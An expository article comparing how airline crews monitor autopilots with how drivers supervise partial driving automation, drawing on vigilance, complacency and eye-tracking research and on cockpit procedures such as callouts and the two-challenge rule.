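# Autopilot monitoring in aviation compared with the supervision of driving automation

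## What do pilots and drivers each do while the automation is in control?

An autopilot keeps an aircraft on a heading, altitude or route that its pilots have chosen. Airliners have carried autopilots for decades. Since about 2013, carmakers have sold similar systems that keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Pilots, and drivers of most of these cars, remain responsible throughout. They must monitor a system that usually works correctly and take control when it doesn't, but they do so in very different settings.

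### The cockpit

Three linked systems do most of the routine flying on an airliner. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a speed or a power setting. The flight management system is a computer that stores the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lists flight planning, navigation, performance management and progress monitoring among its uses.

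Pilots give this equipment both long-term and short-term instructions. *Automatic Flight*, a reference article, uses the term strategic operation for programming a route into the flight management system, which then directs the autopilot and autothrottle. In tactical operation, a pilot dials a new heading, speed or altitude into a panel, for instance when a controller asks for a turn. The autopilot has many modes, each with its own way of climbing, descending or following a course. Hutchins explains in *The integrated mode management interface* that pilots select modes with switches and read the active ones on displays called flight mode annunciators. Some modes change without pilot input, and the crew has to anticipate those changes too.

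Pilots dislike hearing that "the plane flies itself". In Ask the Pilot's *We are told that planes basically fly themselves. How true is this?*, the airline pilot Patrick Smith accepts that pilots spend little of a flight with their hands on the controls, but says the crew must tell the automation when, where and how to do each task. The Boeing he flies has about seven ways to set up an automatic climb or descent. He adds that pilots fly every commercial takeoff and more than 99% of landings by hand. Hammond's *Autopilot* gives the same figures for the British pilots' union, but its wording is so close to Smith's that it is hardly an independent source. Ambrosi (2024), writing as president of the largest airline pilots' union, makes a similar case against reducing the number of pilots in the cockpit.

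The pilot flying is the crew member who controls the aircraft's path at a given moment, by hand or through the autopilot. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a set of recommendations to airlines, describes this pilot as "always controlling the airplane", whether the autopilot is on or off. The other pilot, called the pilot monitoring, is assigned to check the path, the automation and the pilot flying, and to speak up or intervene.

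During an uneventful hour of cruise, the autopilot follows the stored route and the autothrottle holds the speed. The pilot flying might never touch the control column, but should hand over control before starting any task that would distract from the flight path. The pilot monitoring answers the radio and handles messages to the company. When a controller clears the aircraft to a new altitude, a pilot sets it on the panel, and both check that the right mode appears and that the aircraft responds. In the long quiet stretches between such events, they compare position and fuel with the plan, check the engine indications and consider the weather ahead.

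### The car

A typical partially automated car combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows the car behind slower traffic, with lane centring, which steers to keep the car between the lane markings. The driver has to judge whether the road is suitable for these functions. Tesla, for example, intends its Autosteer function for highways with a central divider, clear markings and no cross-traffic, and tells drivers not to use it on very sharp turns or where markings are faded.

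SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts these systems from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation) by the roles that the design gives to the human and the system. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road at all times and respond to whatever the system misses. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says that this driver must be ready to take over "with or without warning".

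At Level 3, conditional driving automation, the system does the whole driving task within set limits and signals the driver to take over when necessary. The driver may stop watching the road but must stay able to respond. According to the standard's earlier edition, SAE International (2016), a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after this signal.

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 moves the job of watching the road from the human to the machine. The 2021 revision calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems", according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*. A driver's inattention does not raise a car's level. In the standard's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

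On a motorway, a driver using a hands-free Level 2 system such as General Motors' Super Cruise doesn't need to hold the wheel or use the pedals. The car keeps its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic ahead. The driver must still watch for roadworks, debris, worn markings and cars cutting in, and must know whether the system is still on. Jalopnik's *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes* describes a camera on Super Cruise's steering wheel that checks whether the driver's eyes are on the road. A passenger may notice a hazard but has no duty to look for one.

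| What needs watching | Airliner in cruise | Car with hands-free Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path and speed | Both pilots | The driver |
| State of the automation | Both pilots, on the mode annunciators | The driver, on the dashboard |
| Surrounding traffic | Air traffic controllers and the crew | The driver |
| Messages and side tasks | Mainly the pilot monitoring | The driver |
| The person in control | The pilot monitoring | A camera |

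### Taking over, and failing to watch

In a prompted takeover, the system alerts the human to take over. An alarm sounds as the autopilot disconnects, or a Level 3 car issues what SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the levels, calls a "request to intervene". In an unprompted takeover, the human must notice the problem without a signal from the system. The driver in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash needed to take over this way. According to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*, the car's Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry turning across its path, the driver, Joshua Brown, apparently did not notice it either, and neither braked.

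Pilots may also have to take over without a prompt. The FAA's guidance describes an "unintended autoflight state", in which the automation guides the aircraft in a way the pilots do not want. This can happen without any equipment failure, for example when a pilot enters the wrong altitude and the autopilot flies to it. Airline pilots and Level 2 drivers have to manage both prompted and unprompted takeovers, whereas Level 3 relies mainly on prompted ones.

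Two weaknesses make unprompted takeovers hard. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s by asking radar operators to watch a clock hand for irregular movements for two hours. According to Scientific American, their accuracy fell sharply after 30 minutes. The second is automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less than the situation requires because it has been reliable. In a cockpit example from Jalopnik, a pilot stops following the altimeter towards the assigned altitude and waits for the altitude alert instead. Unlike the vigilance decrement, complacency may cause a pilot or driver to check too little from the first minute.

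### Bainbridge's ironies

Most writing on this problem goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a British psychologist that deals mainly with process plants and draws some examples from flight decks. The paper begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer cannot automate everything, so the operator is left to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

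Manual skills fade without use, so operators become less able to take over from the automation. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information.

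Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and someone must notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Designers also ask operators to judge the performance of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that an unskilled person cannot be the monitor, because they would not know what to look for. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

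Her remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. If the process can be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If failure comes within a few seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. When failure is slower than that but still leaves less than several minutes, heavily practised responses can give the person more time. Her example of very fast failure was a pressurised water reactor "rather than an aircraft".

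A car at motorway speed does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its emergencies can develop as fast as the reactor's, but unlike an aircraft in flight, it can stop, although a live traffic lane is a poor place to do so.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human to step in, may need the most investment in training their operators. She bases her argument on other people's studies, not an experiment of her own. The half-hour limit on attention she cites comes from a task with far less to look at than a motorway, so it may not apply to driving.

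### How the comparison reached the road

Carmakers borrowed aviation's vocabulary but hardly any of its research. Jalopnik lists Autopilot, Pilot Assist, Super Cruise and Pro Pilot among their product names. When Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, a spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that drivers must keep control and responsibility, "similar to the autopilot function in airplanes" (*Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities*, 2015). That accurately describes a pilot's duty. Within a week, however, owners were posting videos of themselves driving with their hands off the wheel, and one said he had nearly crashed head-on after ignoring the warnings.

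The name "Autopilot" may have had little to do with such behaviour, since people test new gadgets whatever they are called. California's motor vehicle department was worried enough to draft a rule against advertising lower levels of automation as "self-driving" or similar. According to Green Car Reports' *Tesla Autopilot*, the department cited "auto-pilot" as a word that could mislead a reasonable person. Tesla's support page now uses the name "Tesla Assisted Driving Basic" alongside Autopilot.

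Researchers who knew cockpits drew a less reassuring lesson from the similarity between autopilot and driving automation. The best-known statement of it is *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016), by Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA; Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who had studied how pilots manage autopilot modes; and Donald Norman, a design expert. Norman (2016) explains the reasoning in a column with the same title.

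Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it does most of the job but still needs a person for the rest. Driving rarely goes badly wrong, with roughly one road death for every 100 million vehicle miles in the United States in 2014, so most of the time an automated car will not need its driver's help. He argues that people are especially bad at staying alert when nobody needs their help, and that partial automation gives them a false sense of security. Traffic law nevertheless requires the driver to be ready at any moment, which Norman calls "very misguided". He says a driver needs at least ten seconds to notice and understand an anomaly, and a car at 60 mph travels about 900 feet in that time. Airline pilots can take minutes to do the same, despite their training, but at cruising altitude they have that much time.

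Two steps in this argument are weaker than they look. The death rate measures how rarely human driving is fatal, but a Level 2 system may need correcting far more often, and a driver who has to correct it every few miles has a reason to keep watching. The ten-second figure applies to a driver who must first work out that something is wrong, and a driver already watching the brake lights ahead may need much less time. The paper also misdescribed one of its aviation cases, the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show, as a struggle between crew and automation. John Lauber, a former member of the US accident investigation board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear the trees. The three accepted the correction and said it left their conclusions unchanged, which is reasonable because the argument does not depend on that crash.

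Tesla had said that Autopilot works like the systems pilots use in clear conditions. Casner objected, telling Scientific American that "an airplane is eight miles high in the sky", though Norman's figure of five to six miles is closer to the usual cruising height. A pilot in trouble at that height usually has several minutes to respond, along with checklists and a colleague, while a driver may have one second. The objection is strongest for cruise, since an aircraft close to the runway has no height to spare.

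Casner's remark is mostly about time, but it also covers the crew. His later paper with Hutchins, *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019), called for minimum training standards for drivers of partially automated cars. Smith practises automatic landings in a simulator every year, while a Super Cruise driver, according to Jalopnik, only had to watch a short video.

The three differences to test are therefore crew, training and time, and each suggests a different remedy. If pilots cope because a second person is watching, a car needs some substitute for that person. If they cope because of their training, drivers could in principle be given more. If they cope mostly because they have time to recover from lapses, neither remedy will help much in a two-second emergency, and the car itself will have to respond.

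## How well do people watch automation that rarely fails?

Pilots might cope better than drivers simply because they are better at watching automation, whatever the effects of crew, training and time. Airlines select pilots carefully, and watching is part of the job. Testing this means studying people one at a time, without a colleague's help. Researchers have done that with pilots in simulators and with drivers in their own or borrowed cars. The tasks differ too much for percentages to be compared directly, but the ways people fail can be compared.

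### Laboratory experiments

In Mackworth's clock test of 1948, participants watched a clock hand for double steps among single ones. The test involved no automation. Noyes, in a short history of this research, writes that participants typically became slower to respond and less accurate. In Mackworth's results, they missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that, so most of the decline came early. Shorter spells, breaks and feedback on their performance helped, and amphetamines helped for a while.

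The clock test gave people one dull thing to watch and nothing else to do, whereas pilots and drivers usually have other work or distractions. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who had other tasks. Forty participants used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer checked a set of gauges for faults. The computer occasionally missed a fault, and the participant had to catch it.

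An earlier report from the same group (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*) details the design as used with 24 adults. Sixteen gauge faults occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. For some participants, the computer's reliability was constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 faults in every block. For the others, its reliability alternated between those two levels. Participants had ten seconds to catch each fault the computer missed. They knew that it was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

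In the first ten minutes the two groups did about equally well. In every later block, the people with changeable automation caught more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate among people with steady automation stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the computer's gauge checking. The steady group then improved, but its detection rate stayed below the other group's.

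When the computer's miss rate stayed constant, people detected faults no better if it missed nearly half of them than if it missed one in eight. Constant performance impaired detection whether it was good or mediocre. The researchers had predicted this on the theory that people decide early how well a machine works and then stop revising that view. The results fit the theory, but the experiment measured only detection, so what the participants believed about the computer is a guess.

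In the 1993 paper, people also watched the gauges with no other task. They caught the faults very efficiently, and did equally well whether the automation was steady or changeable. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from how people divided their attention. Those with three jobs took attention away from the one the computer was already doing, which is sensible unless the computer misses something. This helps to distinguish complacency from Mackworth's decline, which set in even though his participants had only one job.

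Another experiment in the 1992 report shows that people supervise a task loosely once a computer has taken it over. Eighteen participants had one of three tasks automated for ten minutes at a time and had to note any small irregularities in the computer's performance. They reported 50% of the irregularities in the steering task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. They gave their reports afterwards, so they may have forgotten some irregularities they had noticed.

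Even the better version of this automation missed a gauge fault every five minutes on average, so its failures were not rare. Parasuraman and colleagues thought the same complacency could limit performance with automation that was 99% reliable or more, but they did not test this. Rare failures are hard to study because a researcher can surprise each participant only once or twice before they start to expect failures. The studies of pilots and drivers all had to work around this limit.

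### Pilots and the autopilot's modes

When an autopilot mode changes on a Boeing aircraft, a green box briefly appears around the mode's name. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of these changes. According to the same passage, the misses matter because some pilots wrongly assumed that all vertical navigation modes take their target altitudes from the programmed flight plan.

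The best evidence on individual pilots comes from a 2007 study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens. Mumaw (2000) described its method in *What's it doing now?*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two US airlines each made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded their eye movements. An experimenter acted as the second pilot but gave no real help, so the study tested how well each pilot monitored the automation alone.

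The researchers filled the hour with events that required close monitoring. A late change of runway deleted the takeoff speeds from the computer. Instructions from air traffic control took the aircraft off its programmed route, and the pilot had to restore the right modes afterwards. Three times, the researchers put a false mode on the display to see whether the pilot would notice.

Pilots watched the basic flight instruments, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode displays. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or missed automatic mode changes. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman) gives the clearest numbers. During cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the current altitude. The aircraft would not begin its descent at the planned point unless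 the pilot switched back to another mode, VNAV PTH. Four of the 20 pilots did so in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode but did not change it. Many of the pilots who flew past the descent point were surprised and could not explain why the aircraft had stayed level.

Those nine pilots are hard to classify as inattentive. They had looked at the letters, so telling them to look more often would have done little to help. They may have glanced at the letters without taking them in, or read them correctly without knowing what they implied. Mumaw had already listed weak understanding of vertical modes among the known gaps in pilots' knowledge, and said that airlines taught only the basics of the automation and expected pilots to learn the rest on the job. The published study attributed the problem to shallow processing, poor understanding, and displays that made the state of the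 automation hard to see.

An eye tracker can also understate what a pilot knows. Mumaw and Billman point out that pilots notice some changes with their peripheral vision, such as a moving speed scale or the other pilot's arm reaching for a switch. More often, though, eye tracking overstates what the pilot knows. They cite the Spanair 5022 accident as a case in which a visual check of the wing flaps failed to reveal that the setting was wrong for takeoff. They consider the right control action the best evidence that a pilot has understood something, because the pilot can normally take it only if every earlier step has worked.

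### What pilots think about

Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler took a more direct approach in *Thoughts in Flight* (2014) and asked pilots what was on their minds. Casner is the NASA psychologist who later argued against comparing Autopilot with an aircraft's systems, and Schooler studies mind wandering. In their study, 18 working 747-400 pilots, who averaged about 11,000 flying hours each, flew a simulated arrival into New York's John F. Kennedy airport. A pilot working with the researchers sat in the other seat.

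Each pilot had to cross two points at set altitudes, and the second also at a set speed. The pilots could let the flight computer plan and fly the descent, or they could decide when to start down and enter each altitude and speed themselves. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot to classify their thoughts with a number: 1 for the task at hand, 2 for another part of the flight, such as which approach to expect, and 3 for anything else, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

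| Situation when the pilot answered | Answers | Task at hand | Rest of the flight | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer managing the descent | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Pilot entering each altitude and speed | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Meeting the altitude and speed limits | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Missing them | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Operating the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
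| Hands off the controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The first two rows support the usual case for automation. Pilots who left the descent to the computer thought less about the immediate task and more about the flight as a whole, and they did not daydream more than the others. Pilots at both levels of automation daydreamed when the flight was going well, especially when they had no manual task.

The numbers are small, with only two of the 28 answers during a missed restriction being about something else. The pilots also chose their own level of automation, so those who used less may have differed in other ways. The figures depend on pilots admitting to an experimenter that they were not thinking about flying. Casner and Schooler argued that the true rate in airline service is probably higher, since the pilots knew they were being evaluated and the arrival was short and busy, which leaves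 less time for other thoughts than a quiet ocean crossing.

To their credit, the pilots in the study also seemed to save their daydreaming for moments when it was unlikely to do harm. The experiment did not measure what they noticed, so it could not show whether they judged those moments correctly.

*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) examined how airline pilots carried out routine monitoring duties and how often they missed something. Unlike Mackworth's participants, the pilots did not get steadily worse as the watch went on. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, interruptions from tasks such as talking to air traffic control and setting up the aircraft's systems held off fatigue but also caused pilots to miss events. When nothing interrupted them, the pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to 50% of the time. The overall miss rate was 25%, according to the university.

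Again the pilots tried to choose when to let their minds wander, often doing so when nothing was due. Mumaw and Billman interpreted the results as a sign that pilots can hold off wandering thoughts for a short period that they know to be important. But when the task left no convenient gap, the pilots' minds wandered anyway, and they missed things. A driver supervising a Level 2 system on a busy motorway also has to pay attention for a long time without gaps.

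Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, goes further and argues on theoretical grounds that no human can sustain perfect attention. Even if that claim is too strong, a pilot with 11,000 hours of flying experience may still think about dinner while a researcher sits behind the seat taking notes, so a rule that tells drivers to pay attention at all times will not stop their minds from wandering.

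### Drivers on ordinary roads

Researchers mostly study drivers outside the laboratory, using cameras fitted to cars to record where people look, what they hold and whether their hands are on the wheel. This captures ordinary behaviour over weeks, but dangerous failures are too rare to calculate a miss rate like the one for pilots, so researchers count signs of inattention instead. The driver studies below date from 2018 to 2024, and many of the cars in them are older. Most of the systems required a hand on the wheel, unlike the hands-free ones that carmakers now sell.

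Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). They lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, and ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring.

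With Pilot Assist on, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or letting go of the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. Once they were used to the lane centring, they were more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten drivers is a small group, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. But the change over time matters, because a carmaker or regulator who tests new users for an afternoon would not see it.

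A larger project at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute also suggests this. In a 2019 report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Naomi Dunn and colleagues compared two groups of drivers whose cars combined adaptive cruise control with lane-keeping assistance. Drivers who owned their cars were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off. Drivers who had borrowed a car for a few weeks were less distracted with the systems on. People may be cautious with unfamiliar automation and relax once it has worked well for long enough. However, the two groups were different people in different cars, and the owners may have been keener to take advantage of the technology because they had paid for it.

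As in the laboratory, something else to do and a machine that had been dependable so far were enough to draw drivers' attention away, even if they were not tired or bored. But the change took longer to appear in drivers. Parasuraman's participants had become worse at monitoring after about 20 minutes, even though the automation failed every few minutes and reminded them that it could, while the drivers were still changing after weeks. Perhaps the drivers changed more slowly because a mistake at the wheel can kill, unlike a missed gauge on a desktop computer.

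The insurers' institute published another month-long study in 2024, this time with 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. They drove about 12,000 miles with it on and set off more than 3,800 attention warnings, about one every three miles. The number of warnings is a poor guide to how much they were watching, because the car was checking for force on the steering wheel and about half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on it. Better evidence is that the drivers learned the pattern of the warnings, dealt with each one quickly and went back to what they had been doing.

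### The case that drivers stay vigilant

In an MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues reached a more favourable view of drivers. They analysed recordings from Tesla owners who had driven about 323,000 miles, about 112,000 of them (35%) with Autopilot on, and argued that these drivers had maintained "functional vigilance".

Fridman and colleagues judged how well drivers watched Autopilot by the results, not by counting glances, since a driver who looks away on an empty straight road and back before the next bend may be watching well enough. They examined nearly 19,000 moments when drivers switched Autopilot off and picked out those in which the driver was responding to a difficult situation, which came up about once every nine miles of Autopilot use. They found that drivers had responded to these situations in time.

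This is a fair objection to much of the research on glances and phones. The simulator pilots also let their minds wander when little was happening, and nobody concludes that they were unfit to fly. The Tesla drivers chose when and where to use the system, as drivers do in real life, and the study credited them with choosing sensibly.

However, this measure covers only cases in which the driver took over. It leaves out hazards the driver missed if they went away or Autopilot happened to deal with them, so it cannot give the proportion of hazards that drivers caught. Calculating that proportion would have required an independent list of everything that should have made a driver act.

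The sample is also too small to give a good estimate of how often rare events happen. Even if drivers responded to every serious hazard in those 112,000 miles, the record would still be compatible with about one serious miss every 37,000 miles. That figure comes from a common statistical rule for events that never occurred in a sample. The rule puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of trials, which here are miles. Americans drive 100 million miles for each road death, about 900 times the distance the study covered. The drivers were volunteers who owned an expensive new car and had agreed to let researchers film them, and the work appeared without peer review.

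The most useful finding may be that drivers had to rescue the system about once every nine miles, often enough to keep them aware of its faults. Fridman and colleagues gave this as a likely reason for the vigilance they saw and did not claim that drivers would be as vigilant with a better system. The explanation fits the experiments in which people kept checking automation that varied in quality. It also supports the doubt about Norman's argument from the death rate, because drivers of early Level 2 cars were not waiting years for something to happen. But if frequent problems kept these drivers alert, drivers will have less reason to stay alert as the software improves, and an owner whose car needs help once every 900 miles will watch it differently.

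Later work at MIT also weakens the favourable reading. Alberto Morando and colleagues (2021) examined where Tesla drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off, in 290 cases. Drivers took longer glances away from the road while Autopilot was on than after they had taken over, especially downwards and towards the car's central screen. The two MIT papers do not strictly contradict each other, since a driver can look away for longer and still respond to most problems in time, but longer glances leave less time to respond to a sudden problem.

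### Looking at a hazard and not acting

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road, the goal in the driver studies so far, may not be enough. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), led by Trent Victor of Volvo Cars, shows why in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for half an hour while following another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane and exposed an obstacle, either a stationary car or a bag of rubbish, and the automation did not respond.

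The researchers tried to keep drivers engaged by reminding some of them to supervise when they stopped, and by explicitly telling some what the system could not do and what they were responsible for. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

When a driver supervising automation sees a stopped car ahead, they have to judge whether their own car will brake by itself, whereas an ordinary driver simply brakes. After half an hour in which the car has always braked, the driver naturally expects it to do so again. For the first second or two, a car that will brake late feels the same as one that won't brake at all, and by the time the difference is clear, it may be too late to act. Victor and colleagues concluded that the important part of engagement is understanding the need to act, and that watching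 the hazard and holding the wheel do not give drivers that understanding.

The 28% is not a forecast for public roads. People on a test track may reasonably assume that the organisers will not let them crash, and some may have thought a bag of rubbish not worth swerving for. The half-hour without a fault was also much smoother than the journeys in Fridman's study. But stationary obstacles are familiar on motorways, and in 2024 Ford cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system struck stationary vehicles in two fatal crashes.

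Surveys suggest that some owners have the same expectation of their cars. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the insurers' institute (2022) questioned about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Survey answers may not match behaviour in traffic, but a driver who thinks of the car as self-driving has a reason to wait to see whether it reacts when an obstacle appears.

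Like the drivers, the pilots who left the wrong descent mode in place had looked at the problem without acting on it, but they lacked different knowledge. The drivers could recognize a stopped car but wrongly expected the automation to respond to it. The pilots had to know that three letters after "VNAV" meant that the aircraft would not descend, and apparently many did not. An eye-tracking camera would not have flagged any of the nine pilots or 21 drivers as inattentive.

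### Whether professionals watch better

Experience improves some parts of monitoring. Mumaw and Billman cite studies in which skilled pilots seemed to need shorter looks to read an instrument, and in which experienced pilots knew better which other instruments were relevant to the one they were using. A pilot who reads the panel faster has more attention left for everything else. Most drivers have a comparable skill from years of learning where trouble comes from in traffic, and it's not obvious that a pilot would be better at it.

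The advantage does not extend to automation complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when it is wrong or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. The instructions that failed in Victor's experiment are an example from driving. However, an airline's training programme involves far more than simple practice, so the review leaves open whether more demanding training would overcome complacency.

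Professional pilots also differ from one another in skill and attention. Casner (2014) tested airline pilots' hand-flying and found that those who did worse on the mental tasks, such as keeping track of position without a map display, tended to think more about unrelated things when the automation was on. Pilots who stop following the flight may lose the skill, or pilots who find the flight hard to follow may let their minds wander.

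Professional status alone, then, does not make someone better at monitoring. When a pilot monitors reliable automation alone, the pilot's mind wanders, mode changes go unnoticed, and the pilot may fail to act on a display in plain view. The pilots in *Vigilance impossible* had one advantage in how they timed their lapses. The structure of a flight makes this possible, because a pilot knows when a climb is about to end or an approach is coming and can be ready for it. Motorway traffic is less predictable, so a driver with the same self-discipline would often guess wrong.

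Pilots can also stay involved by talking to each other, which a lone driver can't do. In a 2006 study by Casner, advanced navigation equipment left pilots less aware of where they were, but even perfunctory conversation between pilots about their position and where they were heading next undid the effect.

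## How does a cockpit crew organise monitoring, and how often does it still fail?

Airlines' standard operating procedures set out what each pilot watches, what each must say aloud when something changes, and when one may take the controls from the other. For example, a pilot who has to read out every new autopilot mode has a reason to look at a display that pilots otherwise tend to neglect. The procedures are detailed and mostly sensible, but observers in the cockpit find that pilots often skip parts of them.

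### What the second pilot does

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), an advisory circular on cockpit procedures, says the name "misses the point", because accident data and studies of crews had shown how important this pilot was as a monitor. US Airways had already dropped the term. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002), by two US Airways captains and a NASA scientist, explains what was wrong with the old arrangement. Airlines typically listed the second pilot's duties as working the radio, moving the landing gear and flaps on request and keeping the flight log, and the pilot had to fit monitoring the aircraft around them. If a first officer, the junior of the two pilots, put off loading the takeoff data to help the captain through a complicated taxi route, the captain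 would notice the delay but might not notice how carefully the first officer had been monitoring.

The FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) describes the current duties. Federal rules require airline pilots to monitor, but this circular is only advice on how to do it, and each airline writes its own procedures. The pilot monitoring must work out where the aircraft's present path and speed will lead, and keep up with instructions from air traffic control. When the pilots swap roles, one says so, the other accepts aloud, and they briefly review the state of the aircraft. A pilot returning from a break gets a similar briefing, including the active autopilot modes.

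Only one pilot should be looking down at a time while the aircraft is moving. A pilot who needs to study a chart or type into the flight computer tells the other, who keeps watching. US Airways also let its pilots take turns monitoring during quiet stretches of cruise, provided each said when they were about to relax. Sumwalt and colleagues accepted that nobody stays fully alert through a long ocean crossing. A crew can admit this and plan for it because a second pilot can cover.

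### Callouts and mode checks

A callout is a standard phrase that a pilot must say at a set point in the flight or when a reading goes outside a limit. "One thousand to go" means the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. The airline decides in advance how far the speed, height or rate of descent may stray before the pilot monitoring must speak. In its 2022 guidance, the FAA recommends that airlines define these limits, the words to use, the reply to expect and the conditions for taking control. With a fixed limit, the pilot monitoring does not have to decide whether an error is worth mentioning to a colleague who may be senior and busy.

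The pilot monitoring also checks on the pilot flying by listening for a reply. If the pilot monitoring says "one dot high", meaning the aircraft is one mark above the correct approach path on the display, the pilot flying should answer "correcting" and return to the path. Silence may mean the pilot flying is overloaded or unwell.

Pilots need a separate procedure for monitoring autopilot modes. The FAA advises them to check the mode display every time they select a change on the autopilot panel, and again after any distraction. US Airways taught the sequence "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene". A pilot confirms an entry with the other pilot, activates it, watches the mode display to see that the autopilot responds as expected, and steps in if it does not. Other airlines use "verbalize, verify, and monitor". Airlines must also decide which mode changes pilots should read aloud, since reading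 out every one could interfere with other tasks during a busy approach.

Reading the mode aloud might not have helped the nine simulator pilots who looked at the wrong descent mode and left it in place. The FAA also wants pilots who can explain what a mode does and predict which mode will come next. Some modes stay armed for several minutes before they take effect, so a mistake may not show until minutes later.

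Pilots also need a way to spot a bad number that the computer has calculated correctly from a wrong entry. The FAA recommends "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare the computer's result with a rough figure from experience or a rule of thumb. A crew that finds a discrepancy at the gate has time to consult several sources, but shortly before the descent it may be better to choose a simpler, more cautious plan than to track down the error.

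### From a remark to taking control

When the pilot monitoring sees a problem, they first state it, then suggest a correction, and take the controls if the pilot flying still does not fix it. Many airlines use a two-challenge rule to decide when to take over. In the FAA's example, the pilot flying fails to respond to two successive challenges during an approach, so the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around", breaks off the landing and climbs away. The announcement matters because two people working the controls at once can be as dangerous as the original error.

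The rule covers subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot sits upright with eyes open but has stopped functioning, perhaps because of a stroke. Airlines do not expect anyone to diagnose this during an approach, so two unanswered challenges are enough for the pilot monitoring to take over. The pilot monitoring can also take over from a healthy colleague who is not correcting a problem in time, but this takes more judgement about how serious the problem is and how long it can wait.

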